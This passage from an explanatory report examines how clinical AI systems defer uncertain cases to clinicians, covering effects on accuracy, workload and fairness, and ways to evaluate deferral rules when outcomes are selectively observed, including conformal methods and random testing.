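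These were written cases, so clinicians may behave differently with real patients. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The model deferred because its predictions were wrong, not because it had too few observed outcomes. The experiment therefore shows how clinicians respond to the message, but not whether they know more than an algorithm about patients whose outcomes are rarely recorded.

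The results still matter for how developers build deferral rules. Learning to defer compares the model's accuracy with the clinician's accuracy, usually measured without AI. If developers assume that clinicians get 62% of treatments right but they actually get 55% right after a deferral, the system will hand over cases on which the model would have been right 60% of the time. (The drop from 62% to 55% could itself be due to chance.)

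They also give a rough idea of how well a rule must choose which predictions to withhold from clinicians. Withholding predictions that were mostly wrong raised treatment accuracy from 50% to 55%. For the other conditions, where the model was right 91% of the time, showing the predictions raised accuracy from 76% to 81%. If both effects held elsewhere, withholding a prediction would improve accuracy only when the prediction was more likely to be wrong than right. A rule that defers whenever similar patients are scarce will often withhold correct predictions too. This calculation is crude, because the two sets of conditions differed in difficulty and accuracy counts all errors equally, but it shows that withholding predictions can make treatment less accurate even when a clinician makes every final decision.

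### What a deferral message should tell the clinician

The message in the experiment did not include the model's reason for deferring. The survey by LaRocco and colleagues suggests that clinicians want to know the reason. It covered AI systems that prescribe drugs on their own and pass uncertain cases to a clinician, and 67% of respondents said they would not permit such systems without this handoff.

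The researchers described two uncertain cases without using technical terms. In one, several treatments had good evidence behind them and none was clearly best. In the other, the model had seen too few similar patients. The table shows the two most popular choices for what the screen should display.

| | Ambiguous case | Model lacks knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options, with the model's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
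| Clinical data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Clinicians therefore distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in roughly the same way as statisticians. But even when the model's uncertainty was epistemic, fewer than half preferred that it abstain, and more than a third wanted to see the options. Most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system, and the survey measured their preferences, not what would help them decide correctly.

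A deferral message should at least give the reason for deferring, because different reasons call for different responses. If similar patients are rare, the clinician might call a specialist who has seen more of them. If clinicians seldom test such patients, the obvious response is to consider a test. If doctors usually withdrew treatment from such patients, the message should include a warning that past deaths do not show that recovery was impossible.

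The deferral message should also state that a missing prediction is not evidence that the patient is well. The rise in missed treatments suggests that explaining this to clinicians once during training is not enough, so the statement should appear with every deferral. For the running example, the message could read, "No risk estimate is available. Clinicians tested 400 of 1,000 similar patients and found 40 cases. Nobody tested the other 600, so the missing estimate does not mean that the risk is low."

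Researchers disagree about whether the clinician should also see the uncertain prediction. LaRocco and colleagues argue against showing it when the model lacks knowledge, because clinicians tend to follow a recommendation even when it is wrong. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, prefer to show every prediction and add a warning to the uncertain ones, an approach they call selective friction. Their argument is mainly legal and concerns lending and reoffending risk under British law. They acknowledge that people struggle to interpret uncertainty and that nobody yet knows whether such warnings improve decisions.

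When a prediction depends heavily on an assumption about missing outcomes, showing the counts seems better than showing a single number or nothing. For some comatose patients in the ten-model experiment, the predicted chance of recovery was above 10% or below 1% depending on the model, so a doctor who saw one of those numbers with a warning beside it would not learn how arbitrary it was. With the counts, the doctor would have the evidence without a suggested answer. This is only a proposal and would need the same kind of test that Jabbour and colleagues gave their message.

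### Workload

The effect of deferral on workload depends on who handles the other cases. If clinicians see every patient and the algorithm only advises them, deferral adds no patients and gives them less advice to consider. This could make clinicians more willing to accept the advice they still receive.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 members of the public who each made eight financial decisions. One group received advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise selectively, and the AI gave them no advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers compared how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions. Among those who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance was 53% with selective advice and 38% with constant advice. Among the others, it was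 68% and 73% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

The self-rated experts also seemed to find selective advice less tiring. But they were not professionals, and in cases where the selective-advice group received no advice, the other group received a recommendation for an equally good alternative, which may have annoyed people who were confident in their choice. The experiment makes it plausible, but does not show, that deferral would help experienced doctors accept later predictions.

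If the algorithm handles the other cases on its own, every deferral adds work. The cardiac arrest panel spent 1,032 expert-hours on about 1,400 patients, or about 44 minutes per patient. At that rate, ten deferrals a day would take more than seven hours. Most deferred cases would need less attention than this, but a brief look by a busy doctor would also offer less protection. Deferred cases may also feel harder. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the average difficulty rating on a four-point scale rose slightly, from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 when the model deferred.

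Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, note that an underconfident model defers cases that the system could have handled. Deferral can also be dangerous when it delays treatment. In sepsis, the risk of death rises sharply with each hour of delay, so waiting for review could do more harm than an imprecise prediction. For this reason, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) argues that a high abstention rate is not a goal in itself, and that developers need to show that a physician's review improves the result.

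The cut-off for deferral determines how much work clinicians receive, so it matters who sets it. Only 5% of the prescribers in the survey thought AI companies should have primary responsibility for setting it, while about 60% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a similar body.

### Patients from poorly recorded groups

Deferral is likely to affect some groups much more than others. In the planned kidney injury model, the expected intervals were much wider for Asian patients than for White patients, so a rule based on interval width would defer Asian patients far more often. A rule based on observation probability would likewise defer patients far more often in groups that clinicians seldom test.

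Sargeant and colleagues describe the result as a two-track process. People from well-recorded groups get a decision made with the help of AI, while others more often wait longer for a decision that depends on who reviews their case. Two people who are alike in every relevant way can be treated differently because the model has seen fewer people from one of their groups.

Deferral can also make the remaining predictions less accurate for a small group while improving the average. The following hypothetical example shows how.

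| Group | Correct before deferral | Deferred | Correct among predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, 900 patients | 810 (90%) | 300 (33%) | 582 of 600 (97%) |
| Smaller, 100 patients | 70 (70%) | 50 (50%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Everyone | 880 (88%) | 350 (35%) | 612 of 650 (94%) |

Overall accuracy rises from 88% to 94%, but accuracy in the smaller group falls. It was 70% across the whole group, and is 60% for the half that isn't sent to a human. This happens because the model is most confident about patients with a sign that is informative in the larger group but misleading in the smaller one.

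*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that abstaining on uncertain cases could widen gaps in accuracy between groups in all five of its image and text datasets. Abstaining on more cases sometimes even lowered a group's accuracy. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* examines the same problem in models that predict a number instead of a category. Both studies measured errors among the predictions the models kept, and did not follow what happened to deferred cases.

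A hospital might not notice that a model performs worse for a group with few observed events. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that predicts sudden deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. The model detected 83% of these events in white patients and 57% in Black patients. The paper concludes that the model is fair because the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07), but with so few events, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The study also left out every group with fewer than ten events, which are the groups most likely to need deferral.

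Poor calibration in one group can further distort deferral, because a cut-off based on predicted risk then selects the wrong patients from that group. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction*, the gap between predicted and observed risk was about 2.4 percentage points for Black patients and about 3 points in the opposite direction for patients whose race the hospital recorded as "other" or "unknown".

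The main reply to these concerns is that a wrong prediction may harm the same patients more. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a method for checking whether clinical risk models are fair, gives the example of newborns. Their normal vital signs differ greatly from those of adults, on whom sepsis models are mostly trained, so a model could miss sepsis in newborns when each hour of delay matters. In intensive care, a model that overestimates a group's risk of death could lead doctors to discuss limits on treatment too early.

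The earlier example of two groups with equal risk supports this reply. Clinicians found 20 of the 100 cases in the group they tested less, and a model that counted untested people as negative would predict a risk of 2% for that group. If clinicians tested only people with a predicted risk above 5%, they would test nobody in that group and find none of its cases. If the system deferred instead and clinicians tested as before, they would find 20.

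Deferral is therefore better for this group than the wrong prediction, but it still leaves 80 people undiagnosed. If the deferral message made clinicians less inclined to suspect disease, they would diagnose fewer than 20 of the 100. If every deferred patient were offered a test and accepted it, clinicians could diagnose all 100.

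## Testing a deferral rule and collecting missing outcomes

Testing every deferred patient would also give the hospital outcomes for kinds of patients it has rarely tested. Without these outcomes, it is hard to tell whether a deferral rule works. The core problem, according to *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decisions the system is meant to improve.

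### Error at each level of coverage

Developers normally test a deferral rule on past patients with known outcomes. They rank these patients by the signal that triggers deferral, such as the entropy of the prediction. They then count the algorithm's errors when it keeps the most confident half of the cases, the most confident 60%, and so on. With a good signal, the algorithm makes few errors at low coverage, meaning when it keeps only a small share of the cases.

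This curve can be badly wrong when clinicians chose whom to test. Two groups from earlier examples each have 1,000 patients, of whom clinicians tested 400. In the running example, 40 of the tested patients had the disease. In the group with untested frail patients, only 4 did. A rule that defers the first group and predicts "no disease" for the second has 50% coverage and a 1% error rate among the tested patients it keeps. Its true error rate on all the patients it keeps is 6.4%, because 60 of the 600 untested patients in the second group also have the disease.

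The curve can also make a rule look worse than it is. In the earlier ECG example, clinicians tested 135 of 1,000 patients with normal-looking ECGs and 900 of 1,000 with abnormal ones. A rule could predict "no disease" for patients with normal-looking ECGs and defer the rest. Among tested patients, this rule makes predictions for 13%, and 31% of those predictions are wrong. Among all 2,000 patients, it makes predictions for half, and 7% of those are wrong.

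Developers can easily correct coverage by running the rule on every patient's record, which they can do without knowing any outcomes, but they can't correct the error rate this way.

### Which measures go wrong

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 patients at a time to see how missing outcomes distort common performance measures. Their model used the exact formula that generated the outcomes, so its probabilities were correct. They then hid some outcomes and measured performance on the remaining patients, including positive predictive value, the share of patients labelled as diseased who have the disease.

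| Patients whose outcomes are observed | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Predicted risks appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Correct |
| A random half | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Mostly those with a risk near 50% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 | Correct |
| Mostly those with a risk far from 50% | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Correct |
| All healthy patients, half of the sick | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.61 | Too high |
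| All sick patients, half of the healthy | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.86 | Too low |

The same model therefore has an AUROC from 0.68 to 0.91, depending on whose outcomes are available. If testing depends only on recorded features, tested and untested patients with the same features have the same risk, so calibration is unaffected. But the tested group may contain too many easy or difficult cases, which changes the AUROC. If testing depends only on the disease, the tested sick patients resemble all sick patients, and the AUROC is right. But the tested group has the wrong share of sick patients, so calibration appears to be off.

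Real testing decisions usually depend on both recorded features and unrecorded signs of disease, so neither measure is reliable. In the group with frail patients, a predicted risk of 1% would be perfectly calibrated among those tested.

Weighting each observed case by the inverse of its observation probability corrected every measure in the simulation. But the researchers knew the true probabilities, including how they depended on the disease, while a hospital has to estimate them from its records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single performance figure from such data by assuming that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested (overlap) and that there is no unrecorded link between testing and disease. If clinicians use information outside the record to decide whom to test, the data may give only a range for the algorithm's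 performance.

### Monitoring a model in use

Missing outcomes can lead a hospital to wrongly conclude that a helpful model has got worse, as in the earlier heart attack example. Corbin and colleagues showed this using models that predict whether a blood test will be abnormal. Hospitals order many tests with predictable results, and the models were meant to reduce these. When a clinician orders a test, an alert advises against it if the predicted chance of an abnormal result is very high or very low.

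The researchers trained one model each for haematocrit, troponin and sodium on 40,000 past tests from Stanford's medical records, and simulated their use on 10,000 tests from 2020. If clinicians follow the alerts, they skip the tests that are easiest for the model to predict, so only the uncertain ones produce results. The AUROC on those results was up to 20% lower than the true value.

Deferral creates a similar pattern. If the algorithm handles the cases it is confident about and clinicians test only some of the rest, most new outcomes come from difficult cases. The model then looks worse than it is, while the mistakes a deferral rule is supposed to prevent, those on cases the model did not defer, go unrecorded.

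### Comparing clinicians who test at different rates

Differences between clinicians can fill part of this gap. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced a method called contraction in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) and tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Contraction starts with the clinician who tests the most patients and identifies which of those tests the algorithm would drop.

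For example, a hospital randomly assigns 1,000 patients to each of two doctors. The first tests 400 patients and finds 40 cases, and the second tests 200 and finds 24. The algorithm ranks the first doctor's 400 tested patients by predicted risk and drops the lowest 200. If 32 of the remaining 200 have the disease, the algorithm would have found 8 more cases than the second doctor with the same number of tests.

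Every outcome in this comparison is known. Random assignment also gives both doctors a similar mix of patients, so unrecorded factors such as frailty do not bias the comparison. But with these numbers, a difference of eight cases could easily be due to chance. To be reasonably sure that the algorithm did better, the hospital would need to see the same proportions in about four times as many patients.

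The same data allow a partial check on deferral. If the algorithm had kept the 200 dropped patients and predicted "no disease", it would have been wrong about 8 of them, or 4%. This error rate does not cover the 600 patients the first doctor left untested. If both doctors avoid testing frail patients, contraction cannot detect the disease they miss. It also cannot evaluate an algorithm that recommends testing patients the first doctor would not have tested. Contraction is most useful when at least one clinician tests nearly everyone.

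Assignment also has to be close to random. Emergency patients often see whoever is on duty, which may be random enough unless sicker patients arrive at night or senior doctors take the hardest cases. The matched cohort study of cardiac arrest patients relied on similar variation between hospitals, but its patients were not randomly assigned to countries. Shen and colleagues mention contraction but instead score unobserved cases separately, against expert estimates.

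### Later outcomes as a check

An untested patient who has the disease may show signs of it later, which is why the electrocardiogram study looked at cardiac events within 30 days. Hospitals can use the same check on patients whose cases the algorithm decided itself, by counting how many later have an event that the missed disease would explain.

To estimate the number of missed cases from those events, developers need to know how often missed disease leads to an event. Suppose 30% of untreated patients with the disease have an event within 30 days, compared with 1% of patients without it. If 60 of 600 untested patients are ill, the hospital should see about 23 events. If only 18 are ill, it should see about 11. The hospital could easily tell these two possibilities apart if the 30% figure is right.

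If a hospital assumes that 30% of missed cases lead to an event but the true rate is 15%, 60 ill patients will produce about 14 events and the hospital will conclude that it missed only 29 cases. Later outcomes are therefore better for checking whether the model ranks patients correctly than for measuring how much disease it misses.

The hospital also needs to find out about events that happen elsewhere. Corbin and colleagues give the example of predicting death within a year. A patient who never returns may have died or may be well, and the hospital cannot tell which unless its records are linked to a source such as a national death register. Leaving these patients out would create another group of unobserved cases. Treatment also complicates the check, because patients whose disease was found and treated should have fewer events. A low event rate among treated patients therefore does not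 prove that they were healthy.

This check is not available for patients who died after withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy (WLST).

### Setting a limit on errors in advance

The methods described so far estimate how often a rule is wrong. Developers can instead use conformal selective prediction to choose a rule that keeps errors below a limit. They set aside patients with known outcomes who were not used to train the model, rank them by how risky it seems to trust each patient's prediction, and keep as many as the limit allows.

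A simple version works by counting. With n labelled patients and a limit of α, developers lower the bar for keeping cases for as long as

(errors among kept cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 labelled patients and a limit of 2%, the deferral rule can allow up to 19 errors among the cases the algorithm keeps. The chance that the algorithm will keep the next patient's case and be wrong is then at most (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 2%. The 1 added to the errors allows for the possibility that the algorithm is wrong about the new patient too. This guarantee holds for any model, however bad, because a bad model would reach 19 errors sooner and keep fewer cases.

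Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, extend this idea to errors that vary in size, such as the gap between a patient's predicted and actual stay in intensive care. For each new patient, their method calculates a number E, which is never negative. They construct it so that the error L, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, satisfies

average of (L × E) ≤ 1

The algorithm keeps a patient if E is at least 1/α. For every kept patient, α × E is then at least 1, so L is at most α × L × E. Averaged over all patients, the error from kept cases is therefore at most α.

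Bai and Jin distinguish between limiting errors as a share of all patients and limiting them as a share of the patients the algorithm keeps rather than defers. A hospital could easily confuse the two. If the algorithm keeps 200 of 1,000 patients and is wrong about 20, the error rate is 2% of all patients but 10% of those it kept. The first limit suits a hospital that can tolerate a fixed number of errors. The second is more relevant to the patients whose cases the algorithm keeps, and Bai and Jin provide a separate procedure for it.

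Both guarantees assume that labelled and new patients are exchangeable, meaning roughly that a new patient is like another random draw from the labelled group. Selective testing breaks this assumption. In the group with frail patients, the 400 tested patients include 4 with the disease, so the calculation gives 5/401, or 1.2%. With a 2% limit, the algorithm could decide for the whole group without deferring, although it would be wrong about 6.4% of new patients.

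Bai and Jin use weights to extend the method to populations with a different mix of features, but weights cannot correct for frailty if nobody recorded it.

A limit on errors also does not ensure that the algorithm is useful, because the algorithm can meet the limit by deferring on almost every patient. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a minimum coverage as well. Its method either certifies a rule as meeting both requirements or certifies none. It needs labelled cases to check the error rate and unlabelled cases from the new population to check coverage.

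The method was tested in 1,024 simulated settings where the mix of features differed between the labelled and new cases. It certified a rule in 583 settings when it was given the exact difference, but in only 8 when it had to estimate it. All the certified rules met their guarantees. In a test with real data, on questions about news articles, the method certified no rule. A hospital that wants a low error rate and high coverage may likewise have to accept that its data cannot support both.

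### An audit of patients released without review

Even when every outcome is known, a guarantee about the average patient can hold despite serious errors. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that sorts patients with lung cancer by their risk of dying within two years. For each patient, the system produces a set of plausible outcomes. It releases the patient without human review if the set contains only survival, flags the patient as urgent if it contains only death, and defers to a human if it contains both or neither.

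The researchers trained two models on one public dataset and applied them to another, in which deaths were less common. The second dataset had 123 usable patients, of whom 28 (23%) died within two years. The researchers repeatedly split these patients into three groups: 31 to adjust the predicted risks to the new death rate, 31 to set the threshold for the sets, and 61 to test the resulting rule. This kept them from testing a rule on patients they had used to build it.

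The table shows average results over 200 splits for the model based on clinical features. In every row, the researchers aimed for sets that contain the true outcome 90% of the time.

| Method | Patients sent to a human | Patients who died, among them released without review |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, before adjusting the risks | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, after adjusting the risks | 42.5% | 39.0% |
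| Separate thresholds for deaths and survivors | 95.6% | 1.7% |

After the adjustment, the system sent fewer than half as many patients to a human, which would look like a success to a hospital tracking workload. But it released, without human review, 39% of the patients who went on to die. The usual measure, the share of prediction sets that contained the true outcome, barely changed, falling from 91.7% to 91.0%, so it did not reveal the problem.

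A 90% guarantee allows errors for 10 patients in every 100. About 23 of those 100 will die, and all 10 errors could be among them. The guarantee therefore only ensures that the sets include death for about 56% of the patients who die.

Separate thresholds address this by requiring 90% accuracy among deaths as well as among survivors. They need at least nine deaths in the threshold-setting group, but 31 patients include only about seven on average. With n deaths, the method uses the prediction at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With eight deaths, this would be the ninth prediction, which does not exist, so the system includes death in every set and can't release anyone. The method's low error rate came mainly from sending nearly everybody to a human.

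Using 61 patients instead of 31 to set the thresholds helped only a little. The larger group almost always contained nine deaths, but the system still sent 85% of patients to a human and released 6.6% of those who died. Using 61 patients also left only 31 for testing the result.

The adjustment did not always cause the problem. With a second model, based on features of the tumour scans, the system released 41% of the patients who died, both before and after the adjustment. The exact percentages are uncertain because all 200 splits reused the same 28 deaths. In one split in 20, the adjusted clinical model released 77% or more of the patients who died. The audit counted missed deaths but did not examine whether human review would have helped the released patients, so it does not measure harm.

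Li and colleagues had to exclude patients whose follow-up ended before two years, because nobody knew whether they had died. A hospital that tests selectively is missing far more outcomes. To count the sick patients its system releases, the hospital needs outcomes for the released patients, who are the least likely to be tested.

### When a deferred case produces an outcome

Deferral can supply some of the missing outcomes only if the clinician tests the patient or follows up. Suppose the algorithm defers 300 of 1,000 patients. If clinicians use their usual criteria to choose 100 of those 300 for testing, the hospital gets 100 more results with the same bias as the old ones.

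If the hospital tests all 300 deferred patients, selective testing no longer biases the estimate of their risk. If 30 of them have the disease, the estimated risk is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%. Testing a random 60 would give the same estimate on average at a fifth of the cost, but the interval would widen to about 5% to 20%.

Neither approach checks the 700 patients whom the algorithm kept. The hospital could test a random 5% of them, or 35 patients. If none had the disease, the zero-event calculation would give an upper limit of about 8% for the algorithm's error rate. To show that the rate is below 1%, the hospital would need 299 random tests without a case, which would require nearly 6,000 kept patients if it tested 5% of them. A hospital therefore has to continue random testing for months or years.

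### Testing a random fraction

Clinicians can keep testing whoever they think needs a test while the hospital also tests a random sample of the others. In the group with frail patients, clinicians tested 400 people and found 4 cases. If the hospital also tested a random 60 of the other 600, it would find about 6 cases. Each of the 60 represents ten of the 600, so the hospital would estimate 60 missed cases and a risk of 6.4% for the whole group (64 in 1,000).

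Allowing for chance, the 60 random tests would put the risk between about 3% and 12%. Without them, the records were consistent with any risk from 0.4% to 60.4%. The new range still includes the 5% action threshold, so the algorithm should defer. But the random tests would have revealed an error that clinicians would not have found by ordering thousands more of their usual tests.

A random sample works only if the patients in it have the test. If clinicians excuse frail patients, or those patients refuse, the sample will lack their outcomes, just as the original data did. The hospital should then record who dropped out and why, and apply its results only to the kinds of patients who had the test.

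Corbin and colleagues propose a version that adds no tests. Their alert advises clinicians to cancel a blood test they have already ordered. If the hospital withholds the alert at random, for instance in 5% of cases, the clinician goes ahead with the test as planned and the result becomes available. At that 5% rate, each of these results counts as 20 when the hospital calculates the model's performance.

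In their simulation, this recovered the true AUROC for all three blood tests. The hospital also doesn't have to work out why clinicians ignore some alerts, because it knows the chance of withholding each one. It must leave out results from clinicians who ordered the test despite seeing the alert, since they may have had unrecorded reasons. Withholding fewer alerts makes the estimate less precise. If the hospital withheld only 1% of alerts, each result would count as 100.

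The simulation used only tests that clinicians had already ordered, so it provides no evidence about patients for whom nobody considered a test. This approach suits algorithms that discourage testing, but an algorithm that decides whether to start testing would require extra tests.

### Learning only from reviewed cases

Another approach is to let the system learn while it runs from whatever outcomes its deferrals produce. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* shows why such a system has to be cautious at first. In that paper, a language model answers questions and reports its confidence, and the system learns how often answers at each confidence level are right.

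Suppose a system should defer unless at least 90% of its answers at a given confidence level are right, but only 80% are. There is a 33% chance that the first five answers it checks are all right. If it relied on those five, it would stop deferring at that level, so it would never detect that one answer in five is wrong.

The paper's method instead uses a pessimistic estimate of accuracy, the lowest value reasonably compatible with the answers checked so far. If all n checked answers were right, this estimate is

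e^(−φ/n), where φ = ln T + ln(ln T)

and T is the number of rounds the system will run, with at most one question in each. For 1,000 rounds, five right answers out of five give an estimate of only 17%, so the system keeps deferring. It would need 84 right answers in a row to reach 90%. The method also takes into account how many cases are already waiting, because an additional deferral delays the others.

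The researchers tested the deferral rule on mathematics and medical exam questions, and assumed that experts always give the right answer. In a hospital, a deferred case may still have no reliable outcome.

Caution also does not protect against later changes. The method relies on accuracy at each confidence level staying the same. Once it starts accepting answers at some level, a decline caused by new equipment or a different mix of patients could go unnoticed. Checking a random sample of the accepted cases would detect this, though some of the tests would turn out to be unnecessary.

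*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an extreme example of this problem. A decision-maker uses a model to accept or reject people and sees outcomes only for those it accepts. Once a certain kind of model is in use, everyone it accepts has the same feature value and the same good outcome. Retraining on the accepted cases therefore cannot show whether rejecting the other people was right.

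| Approach | Can it reveal errors on kept cases? | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians test deferred patients as usual | No | Repeats the old selection |
| Test every deferred patient | No | Many tests |
| Test a random fraction of kept and deferred patients | Yes | Slow to detect rare errors |
| Learn only from reviewed cases | Only before the system stops deferring such cases | Reviews must reveal the true outcome |

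Testing a random fraction of patients seems the best choice for most hospitals where possible. The fraction can start small, and the hospital can test more patients in groups with the widest range of possible risks, as long as it records each patient's chance of selection and never sets that chance to zero.

### Where random testing is acceptable

Randomly withholding an alert is fairly easy to justify, because the patient still gets the test a clinician already ordered. Adding a cheap, safe test is also reasonable if patients agree to it. The laboratory might run one more measurement on blood it already has, or a nurse might phone a random sample of patients after 30 days.

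Invasive tests are harder to defend because catheterisation carries risks and a patient at very low risk of heart disease has little to gain from it. The case for testing is stronger when clinicians disagree about whether to test a group, since those patients might reasonably be tested or not anyway. Otherwise, the hospital could randomly select patients for a safer check, such as a repeat ECG or a later appointment, and accept less certain outcomes. It should never use random selection to deny a test that a clinician thinks a patient needs.

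Random assignment cannot be used for decisions about withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy (WLST). Randomly continuing treatment would keep some patients on life support against their own or their family's wishes, and randomly withdrawing it would kill some who could have recovered. A study could include only patients whose families agreed to continue treatment, but those patients might differ from others in ways the medical record does not show.

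A hospital can still ask every family to wait for the same minimum period before considering withdrawing treatment because of a poor prognosis, unless the patient would not have wanted treatment at all. Doctors would then observe anyone who wakes during that time.
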